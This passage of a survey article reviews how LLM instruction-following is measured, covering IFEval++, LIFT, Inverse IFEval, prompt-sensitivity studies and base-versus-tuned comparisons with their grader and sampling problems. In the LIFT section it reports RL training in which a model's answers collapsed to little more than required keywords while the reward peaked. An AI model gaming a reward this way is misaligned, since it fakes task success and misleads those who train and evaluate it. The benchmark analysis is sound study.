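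Low scores on unfamiliar constraints can be defended on the grounds that few people need, say, ten palindromes. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints may sometimes seem "unnatural or contrived", because a program had to be able to check them easily. Some constraints also conflict with the task. A model can hardly write a usable tiramisu recipe without repeating a word, for example. The researchers tried to screen out prompts where a model could not both do the task and obey the constraint, but milder conflicts remain, and a model that favors the task will lose points.

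Programs that check only form also give points for very little. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026), a degenerate baseline scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 scored by GPT-2, a model from 2019. The baseline earned its points mainly on formatting, such as length and keywords, rather than on constraints that depend on content.

This defense works less well for Opus 4.7 than for most models, because Anthropic advertised it as taking prompts literally. A literal model should write the odd recipe if the user asks for it. About a dozen of the 58 constraints, such as templates, date formats and word ranges, are things people do ask for. The published totals don't show whether Claude's misses were on these or on the palindromes. Most customers can ignore the score if the misses were on the palindromes, but misses on templates would be a problem for a company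 that feeds the output into other software.

### Instructions that go against training habits

A constraint can be unfamiliar because it is rare, or because training has taught the model to do the opposite. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests the second case. The researchers listed habits that models usually learn from example answers, such as commenting code and using bullet points, and created eight types of request that call for the opposite. The test has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. Judge models grade the answers, and they agreed with human experts 98% of the time after the researchers tuned the judges and their prompts for each type.

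OpenAI's o3 came first, with about 76% in both languages. Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell from fifth on IFEval to fifteenth, with 40% in English. The models are from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but Qwen's drop in rank is the same sort of failure to carry over that IFBench found.

Not all eight types measure whether a model follows instructions, though. One example asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs, which is a plain instruction that a real user might give. Claude 4 Opus met such requests only 47% of the time in English, against 73% for GPT-5. Another type gives a multiple-choice question with no correct option. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, so they make 1,520 in 20 days, but the choices run from 1,516 to 1,519. To pass, the model has to point out the mistake, although the prompt doesn't ask it to. This is a useful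 ability, but a model that picks the nearest option has not disobeyed an instruction. Claude 4 Opus scored 30% on this type and GPT-5 scored 60%.

Zhang and colleagues say that the requests need not be practical. They compare the test to an IQ test, whose puzzles also don't come up in daily life. The comparison holds only if success on the odd requests predicts success on ordinary ones the model wasn't trained on, and the rankings alone don't establish this.

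### Constraints on one part of an answer

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at AI21 Labs tried to make both the task and the constraints matter. Their benchmark has 784 tasks. In most of them, the model drafts a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In an example about the ice hockey world championships, the history section must trace the first official tournament, be in German, and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. Requiring an English word in a German section is odd, so this test is contrived in places too. A program checks the language and how often the word appears, and a judge model checks the content. Following the outline earns 10% of the score, and everything else earns 90%.

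For comparison, some tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole answer, as in IFEval and IFBench. The researchers ran 17 models eight times on each task. The averages for five of them were:

| Model | Constraints on one section | Constraints on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
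| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 drops from first place to fifth of the nine models in the main comparison when the constraints cover the whole answer. A customer who drafts reports section by section and one who sets rules for a whole reply could reasonably choose different models.

The right-hand column calls for some caution because GPT-5 nano ties with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Goldstein and colleagues report that the number of constraints doesn't explain the drop among the leading commercial models. They also say that their process doesn't check a task's constraints against one another. Contradictions may matter more when every constraint applies to the same text, which could lower strong models' scores, but this is a guess. The judge model is also imperfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect) of 0.73 against human graders.

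In the left-hand column, Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on documents that have to make sense, whereas Opus 4.7 trailed it by at least 17 on IFBench. This gives some support to the view that contrived constraints exaggerate Claude's weakness. But the Claude versions differ, and LIFT gives partial credit where IFBench gives none. Partial credit also raises every model's score. If a document has 20 equally weighted constraints and a model meets each one 96% of the time, with independent misses, it will score 96% on average, but only about 44% of its documents will be fully right.

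The researchers also used LIFT to revisit the training question. They used reinforcement learning to train models the size of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once on the 29 constraint types from the IFBench project and once on their own tasks, where most of the reward depends on content.

 

| Qwen2.5-7B's score on | Before | After IFBench-style training | After LIFT training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
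| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF (expert-written criteria) | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |

With the IFBench-style training, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, while the reward reached its maximum. Some answers consisted of little more than the required keywords. By step 390 the median was 18 words. This collapse did not occur with LIFT training, or with a version of LIFT that applied the constraints to the whole answer, so rewarding content probably prevented it.

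However, rewarding content did not make the skill general. LIFT training raised the LIFT score by 40 points, but raised scores on the other three tests by only about one point each. On AdvancedIF, which neither training set was modelled on, each recipe changed the score by less than two points.

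## Does the ability survive a change of wording?

A model can score lower even on constraints it was trained on if the details of the request change. Dong and colleagues, who measured GPT-5's near-perfect IFEval score, first tested this with word limits. They turned 48 IFEval prompts that set a length into templates, then used a program to fill in "at least", "at most" or "around" and a multiple of ten from 50 to 800. Using every combination gave 10,944 prompts.

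Qwen3-8B's results varied erratically as the number in the word limit changed. Raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make many answers fail, although any answer that fits the first limit also fits the second. A model that can reliably write to a given length shouldn't fail because the limit rose by ten words. Results were least stable for limits worded with "around", and the larger Qwen3-32B had the same problem.

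### One request in ten versions

Dong and colleagues then built IFEval++, which extends the idea to all 541 IFEval prompts. For each prompt, a language model wrote nine "cousin prompts", which ask for nearly the same thing with small differences in wording or detail. There are three cousins of each kind in the table, where the original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

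| Kind of cousin | What changes | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks for a "blog-style article" on the best strategies for sleeping well, with the same minimum | At least 400 words |
| Added distractor | Adds a rule: plain text, with one blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed constraint or task | Asks for around 450 words | Around 450 words |

The program doesn't check the distractor, so a model that ignores the rule about blank lines can still pass. The test measures whether the extra rule affects how well the model follows the original one. Some constraints, such as replying in JSON, have no number to adjust, so the rewriting model kept the format and changed the task instead.

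Automatic rewriting can produce impossible prompts, such as one that requires more than ten sentences in fewer than eight words. The researchers therefore had GPT-5-mini check every cousin prompt. They included the grading code in its instructions so it could compare each prompt's requirements with what the code measures. In a test on 3,900 prompts with deliberate errors, the checker missed five.

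They also found errors in IFEval itself. One prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the program passed only answers with fewer than six. Another told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and to use no commas. With these errors, even a model that followed instructions perfectly would score below 100%. The researchers corrected the prompts before their experiments.

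Their metric, reliable@k, gives credit only if a model passes all k versions of a request. For one test case, let p₁ be 1 if the answer to the first prompt passes and 0 if it fails, and so on up to pₖ. Then:

reliable@k = 1 if p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ = k, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over the 541 cases. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. With k = 10, which covers the original prompt and its nine cousins, a model that passes only nine prompts scores zero for that case. Dong and colleagues graded strictly and always chose each model's most probable next piece of text, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences between cousins.

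The study tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. For five of them, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model passed every prompt in the group.

| Model | Original only (IFEval) | Original and 3 rephrasings | Original and 3 with distractors | Original and 3 with changed constraint or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
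| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 came first, but it still lost 18.3% of its IFEval score. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, lost 61.8%.

IFEval++ also separates models that score too near the maximum on IFEval to be told apart. Five proprietary models scored between 93.3% and 95.9% on IFEval, a difference of only 14 prompts. On all ten versions, their scores spanned about eight points.

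Rankings changed too. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th among the open models on IFEval to 7th on IFEval++. The ten-place rise overstates the change, because the models in second to eighth place were within 2.2 points of one another. Still, Gemma narrowly overtook a model that had beaten it by four points on IFEval.

### How much of the drop comes from the wording?

Part of any such drop comes from requiring ten passes instead of one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten versions of a case 0.959¹⁰ of the time, or about 66%. It passed all ten in 78.4% of cases, so its failures tended to fall on the same cases. If the same 4.1% of cases had failed in every version, the score would have stayed at 95.9%.

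If GPT-5 also passes 95.9% of the cousins, it fails an average of 0.41 of the ten prompts in each case. Those failures are all in the unreliable cases, the 21.6% where it missed at least one prompt, so it fails about two of the ten prompts in each of those on average. A developer who tried the prompt once or twice would probably not notice a problem.

Dong and colleagues also gave four open models each IFEval prompt ten times, with random sampling. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten repeats in 85.6% of cases, compared with 92.1% for a single try and 71.0% for ten different versions of the prompt. Repetition alone would explain about a third of its loss. Qwen3-8B fell from 87.6% for a single try to 71.0% for ten repeats and 58.8% for ten versions, so repetition would explain more than half of its loss. This split is approximate because the test with different versions didn't use random sampling.

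Much of the remaining loss comes from changes that go beyond wording. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 3.2 points when it had to pass three rephrasings as well as the original, but about 12 with distractors or changed constraints. Some of the changed constraints are also harder to meet. For example, "around 450 words" is harder than "at least 400 words" because an answer can also be too long. The rephrasing figures are the relevant ones for a customer who makes the same request in different words, and they are fairly reassuring for good models.

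Pass rates fell much more for some constraints than for others. Across six strong models, including GPT-5, the average pass rate for giving the answer a title was 99.1% on single prompts and 96.0% on all ten versions. The rate fell from 92.5% to 56.8% for JSON, and from 79.7% to 38.7% for writing entirely in capitals. But the JSON result is based on only 17 IFEval prompts, and an added formatting rule may make JSON harder to produce even when a model could satisfy both.

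Some faulty cousin prompts may have passed the checker. Dong and colleagues reply that GPT-5 could not have scored 78.4% if many cases were impossible. That score does limit the share of cases containing an impossible prompt to 21.6%, but such prompts could still account for every case GPT-5 failed.

When the researchers asked two Qwen models to rate from 0 to 9 how confident they were of following a prompt, the ratings predicted success barely better than chance. Training on more cousin prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on all ten versions from 34.8% to above 45%. But the training prompts came from IFEval, as the test prompts did, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain may be practice on near-copies.

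Generating several answers and keeping one that passes a check worked best. With three tries per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. A developer can do this for word limits or valid JSON, but not for requirements that no program can check.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of grading?

Researchers had worried about prompt wording well before IFEval++. On one science test, changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" reversed the ranking of four open models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the grader.

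The researchers tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and three small proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the request for the answer. Where a benchmark had a conventional automatic grader, the researchers compared it with a judge model. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and classified whether the reply meant the same thing as the correct answer.

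For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was likelihood scoring. The program compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice instead of reading a written answer. If the model is about to write "The answer is B", nearly all the probability is on "The", and the program compares the tiny amounts left for A, B, C and D. A new template can easily reorder those amounts even if the model would still have written B. Rigid matching has a similar problem on open-ended questions, where it can mark a correct answer wrong because of unexpected wording.

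On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also changed less between templates. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

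A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, the conventional grading program already accepted equivalent formulas, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either grader.

However, the judge did not remove all the instability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers present as evidence of stability. But for the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

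A stable average can hide such changes. A model may score 90 out of 100 under two templates but miss ten different questions each time, so 20 questions change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues mainly measured averages and rankings, whereas reliable@k measures consistency on individual cases, so their results don't contradict those of Dong and colleagues. With a good grader, one template may be enough to compare two models, but a customer may still find that a request works in one wording and fails in another.

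The objection is also weaker when a program checks the constraints. A correct answer to a trivia question can take many forms, but a 640-word answer to a request for at most 600 words fails under any reading. Strict grading still produces some artifacts, so loose grading might have made the drops on IFEval++ somewhat smaller.

Judge models can be inconsistent too. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether an answer broke a rule, first giving them only that rule and then a longer list that included it. In one example, an answer told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given OpenAI's full list of rules for its models.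 All the judges they tested became less consistent as the list grew, almost always by becoming more lenient.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim, in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested an instruction that leaves little room for interpretation. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and labelled the four options with numbers, letters or Roman numerals. They told each model to pick the correct option and respond with only its label. The grader accepted only exact matches.

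| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 63.1 | 42.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 63.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 72.3 | 71.1 | 71.6 |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the lowest scores, since choosing valid labels at random would score about 25%. Phi-3's zeros and Llama's 15% suggest that these models usually wrote something other than the bare label, perhaps the label followed by the option's text. Lim and Lim confirm that answers often fell outside the permitted set.

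Whether this is an artifact depends on how the score is used. The 15% is clearly wrong as a measure of Llama's knowledge of biology or law, and a grader this rigid can even reverse a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. But the prompt included an instruction to respond with only the label. Software designed to receive "II" may well stop working if it gets "II. Mitosis", which is a real failure for its owner.

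Llama 3.3 70B was also the best open model on IFEval++, so reliability on one kind of small change doesn't guarantee it on another. Lim and Lim's results call for some caution because they compressed all the models to 4-bit precision to save memory, which may have made them worse at following instructions, and ran the largest ones on only about 700 MMLU questions. Compressed models can still handle all three kinds of label, as the two 32-billion-parameter models in the table did.

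In another experiment, the researchers deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Average scores fell to 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals, well below chance. The researchers count this as a failure to follow instructions, but pointing out that the options are missing is arguably more useful than picking a label.

Developers can often avoid the problem by using numbers. They can also use structured output, where the software around the model restricts what it can write. Lim and Lim left out structured output because they wanted to test how the models respond to a plain instruction.

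### Looking inside the model

Researchers can avoid the dispute about graders by measuring changes inside the model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, using multiple-choice questions and five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

Their method breaks down the model's preference for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. For two words, the contribution is what the pair adds beyond the effect of each word alone. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner:

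I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

Here v is the log-odds the model gives to the correct answer when the researchers mask all the other words in the question and its options. Larger groups work the same way, with more terms.

One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched a model's answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, as if the "not" no longer affected the model's answer.

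To score a model, Qin and colleagues divide each change by the average size of the two contributions. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the contribution reverses its sign. The change for "lay" and "eggs" scores about 0.03, and the change for the larger group scores 2. The 50 models' average scores across questions and pairs of templates ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B v0.3.

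Almost all the instruction-tuned models were more stable than their base models, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same series. Solved examples in the prompt also helped. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts, were less stable than models that use all their parts. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the template may send the text through different parts. They found the same four patterns when they paraphrased or reordered instructions in open-ended tasks.

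In the sample cases, most of the important contributions shifted even when the answer, which is all a user sees, stayed the same. The scores therefore overstate the practical problem, although models with higher scores did tend to change their answers more often. All four factors mainly stabilized contributions from small groups of words, and contributions from large groups remained unstable. If this also holds for long requests, even a large, well-tuned model may remain sensitive to the wording of an instruction whose meaning depends on many words at once.

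Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why equivalent prompts can lead to different answers. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning. For small differences, the change in the log-probability of the next piece of text, y, has an approximate upper limit:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

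The gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in the representation. If training had taught the model to treat the two prompts as the same, the distance between their representations should shrink as they pass through its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, it grew from almost zero to about 70. This growth allows the answers to differ but doesn't guarantee that they will, because it raises only the upper limit on the change in log-probability. The models that Liu and Chu tested had at most four billion parameters, so this explanation may not apply to the leading models.

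### Reordered and reversed questions

The order of the options can matter as well as their labels. Megagon's *Order Matters*, an early study of multiple-choice tests, found that reordering the options changed models' scores by up to 75%.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. Suppose a model answers "yes" to both "Do you approve of this plan?" and "Do you oppose this plan?" It may tend to write "yes", or it may tend to pick whichever option comes first in the prompt, and reversing the question doesn't show which. Huang (2026) therefore varies the direction of the question, the order of the options and the answer labels independently, which gives eight versions. The cause is position if the model keeps choosing the first option when "no" comes first, and the word itself if the model keeps choosing "yes" wherever it appears.

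Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a commercial test of this kind, AA-Symmetry, in November. It has 120 questions and 440 variations that reorder options, swap labels or negate yes-or-no questions. The published scores are mainly for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each.

A question scores 0 if the model's top choice changes between versions. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis rescales the probability p of that choice in each version to (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of options, so that chance becomes 0 and certainty becomes 1. The question's score is 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest rescaled values. For example, if a model picks the same one of four options every time, with probabilities between 0.70 and 0.85, the rescaled values run from 0.60 to 0.80 and the score is 0.80.

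In the November results, the decision model Mammoth 27B gave the same answer across variations on 99% of questions, Drex Max v1.1 on 91%, and Clef on 67%. According to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), Snap 1.3 now leads the updated test with 92 out of 100, followed by Bison 31B with 89. Snap 1.2 scored 81, so a new version of a model can improve a good deal on this measure.

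These scores are weak evidence about chat models, which write their answers freely. The scores also don't reward correct answers. A model that said it did not know in reply to every version of every question, always with the same confidence, would score 100. Artificial Analysis attributes Mammoth's lead in November to how often it said, with high confidence, that it did not know.

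## Does instruction tuning help in every setting, compared with the base model?

Most of the tests so far compare instruction-tuned models with each other, so they don't test the older claim that instruction tuning improves on the base model. For open-ended requests, the evidence strongly favors the tuned model. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two small tuned models with their base versions on AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better of two answers. The base version won 2.4% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 4.7% for OLMo 7B.

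The base models seem to have lost mainly because they didn't write the kind of text that counts as an answer. Base models trained on about 1,000 good answers, with the requests deleted, won about 43% of comparisons with the fully tuned versions. Three hand-written rules also helped a lot, raising Llama 2's win rate to 24.4% without any training. The rules made the model gradually more likely to stop, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. If tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, it may add little on tasks where a base model can show what it knows, such as sums or multiple-choice questions.

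Two more recent studies found that tuning sometimes lowers scores on such tasks. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found large losses when the prompt had no solved examples. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), every prompt had solved examples, and half of the tuned models still scored below their base versions.

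### A 33-point loss in grade-school mathematics

Munjal and colleagues tested eight open base models and their tuned versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. Each model attempted every problem 20 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@20. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for five of the eight pairs.

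| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, eight examples | Base, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| Llama3-3B | 61.9 | 56.7 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.6 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 97.9 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base version led in seven of the eight pairs, and in five of them by about 27 to 33 points. With eight examples, the base and tuned versions each led in four pairs, and no gap was larger than 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on reasoning.

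The tuned models' zero-shot scores look strange, though. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scores 17 points higher than Kimi K2, which is more than a thousand times larger. The tuned Kimi K2 is clearly capable of grade-school math, since it solved 94% of the much harder competition problems in Math-500, another test in the same study.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) got much higher scores from similar models. They put 274 GSM8K questions to the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, also without examples and with a request to reason step by step. With one attempt per question, each model missed seven, a score of 97.4%. The researchers had removed 26 faulty questions from their sample of 300, but each model would still have scored 89% if it had failed all of those too. Munjal and colleagues may have used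 an earlier version of Llama 3, but this is unlikely to account for a difference of 30 points or more.

The more likely cause is the answer format. Munjal and colleagues told the tuned models to return only a JSON object, with their reasoning in one field and a short answer in another. A program then repaired common mistakes such as a missing bracket. The base models could respond in any format, and a small helper model extracted the first final answer. A tuned model therefore had to follow an extra instruction for a correct answer to count. The eight examples may have helped mainly by showing the required format.

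This is only a guess until someone reads the failed answers, because the paper's printed examples come from Math-500. If it is right, the 58% for Llama3-70B reflects its ability to reason inside a JSON field, which could matter to a developer. It would not show that tuning had damaged the model's arithmetic.

### Twenty attempts, made in two different ways

The format may explain why the tuned models scored so low, and the base models may have scored so high because of how the researchers generated the 20 attempts.

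Pass@20 is generous to a model that is often wrong, as long as it is wrong in different ways. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model that is right only 10% of the time would score 88% if one correct answer in 20 attempts were enough for credit. Reliable@k is the opposite, giving credit only when every answer in a group passes. A developer with a program that recognizes correct answers could use 20 attempts, but most users read only one.

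The formula assumes independent attempts, but the tuned models' attempts were nearly copies of one another. Munjal and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses the next piece of text. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each piece according to its probability, and lower temperatures favor the most likely piece more. Suppose the two most likely pieces have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.05, the ratio becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so the model almost never picks the second.

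For the base models, the researchers used a branching method from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024). The program takes the 20 most likely ways to begin the answer and has the model continue each one with the most likely text. One attempt might begin with "18", another with "She" and another with "First". The attempt that begins with a number starts with a guess at the answer, while the others may work through the problem first. Because every attempt begins differently, the base models got 20 distinct tries.

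Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to see whether base models could catch up when paired with stronger sampling, and they leave a comparison with identical sampling for future work. Wang and Zhou had already run a small test close to this. They applied the branching method, with ten branches, to both versions of Mistral 7B and kept the answer with the highest model confidence. On GSM8K, the base version rose from 9.9% to 25.1% and the tuned version from 31.2% to 38.2%. The tuned version stayed ahead, but its lead narrowed from 21 points to 13.

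Whether a trained model outperforms its base model can depend on the number of attempts, even when the sampling is the same. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics problems, using the same temperature and the same prompt without examples. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

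Lucky guesses explain little of that lead. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved at least once, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

The base model doesn't always overtake the trained one as attempts increase. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base version on competition problems however many attempts both had. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the wider debate as unresolved. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is also only one part of ordinary instruction tuning. Still, these results make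 it hard to tell from a pass@20 score which model is better, because the order could be different at pass@1.

### A gap that depends on the grader

Munjal and colleagues graded the same Math-500 answers with two programs, a standard grader and Math-Verify. The table shows the tuned version's score minus the base version's, in points.

| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
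| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama3-3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |

The programs check whether two pieces of mathematical notation mean the same thing, and both make mistakes. In one example, Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. In another, both programs rejected "C" because the answer key had "(C)".

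With Math-Verify as the grader, the tuned version leads in five of the eight pairs, ties in one, and trails in the other two by four and two questions out of 500. So on this test, changing the grader removes nearly all the evidence that tuning does harm, although Math-Verify is not clearly the better of the two graders.

The grader also affects how much worse tuned models do when a problem is altered so that a memorized solution no longer works, a drop the paper describes as large. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 38 points lower on the altered problems than on Math-500 under the standard grader, but 16 points lower under Math-Verify. Under either grader, the drop can't be attributed to tuning, because the paper gives no base-model scores on the altered problems.

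### Medical calculations and two nearly identical rows

Munjal and colleagues used *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) to test whether the benefits of tuning carry over to another field. The benchmark has 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that requires one of 55 medical calculators. The model has to recall the formula or scoring rule, find the right values in the note and do the arithmetic. For most calculators that use an equation, an answer within 5% of the correct value passes. Calculators that add up points for risk factors or symptoms require the exact total.

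With no examples and a request to reason step by step, the base version led in six of the eight pairs, including by 6.8 points for Llama3-70B and 6.1 for Kimi K2. The tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 led by 4.8 and 2.8 points. Adding one solved example didn't close the gap, and the tuned version's deficit grew to 19.1 points for Llama3-70B and 14.6 for Kimi K2. On GSM8K, eight examples had nearly closed the gap.

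At least one of the rows behind these results looks like a mistake. These are the scores of two base models from different developers, with no examples in the prompt:

| Base model | Lab | Risk | Physical | Severity | Diagnosis | Date | Dosage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 54.74 | 62.50 | 85.42 | 46.25 | 81.67 | 28.33 | 27.50 |
| Llama3-3B | 54.74 | 62.50 | 86.25 | 46.25 | 81.67 | 28.33 | 27.50 |

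The MedCalc rows for the two 3-billion-parameter base models differ only in the "physical" category, by two questions out of 240. On GSM8K the same two models were 30 points apart. They are also the only base models whose MedCalc score fell when the prompt included an example, and both beat the base version of Llama3-70B by ten points. Perhaps someone scored the same file twice. Elsewhere in the paper, the base Qwen3-0.6B with one example has exactly the same eight figures as the base Qwen3-8B with none. If we leave out the two 3-billion-parameter pairs, the base version still leads in four of the remaining six pairs when the prompt has no examples, so the overall direction doesn't depend on the suspect rows. But the two largest gaps with step-by-step prompts and no examples, 33 and 23 points, do depend on them.

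Luck is a bigger problem on this test than on GSM8K. If the answer is a point score from 0 to 8, a model that guesses at random 20 times will be right at least once in 91% of cases (1 − (8/9)²⁰). The base Qwen3-0.6B "solved" 93% of the diagnosis questions, where the answer is a point score, but only 5% of the date questions, which are much harder to guess. GPT-4 answered 28% of the diagnosis questions correctly with one attempt at each.

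The pattern holds across the models. In the three categories with point scores, base versions led in 23 of 24 comparisons without examples, and in the other four categories they led in 21 of 32. The tuned models' 20 attempts were so alike that they had much less chance to benefit from luck. The tuned Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 20.8% when Khandekar and colleagues asked it to answer directly with one attempt per question, and 21.8% when Munjal and colleagues gave it 20 attempts, although the prompts may have differed.

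The answer key has faults too. According to *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), audits found that many of the original answers were wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute. The highest published result collected in one of those audits, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), was about 74%, from a model trained specifically on this benchmark. The base Kimi K2 reached 89.4% with one example and 20 attempts. If the key contains many errors, some of those successes probably match wrong answers.

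### Mixing the base and tuned weights

İrsoy and colleagues avoided sampling altogether on many of their tasks, and compared more models. They also tested versions between the base model and the tuned one. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open model's base and tuned versions have the same arrangement of weights with different values. The researchers mixed them with a method called partial adaptation:

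mixed weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully tuned model. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the tuned one, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.24. The method needs no further training. The researchers tried nine evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1 on 18 pairs of models.

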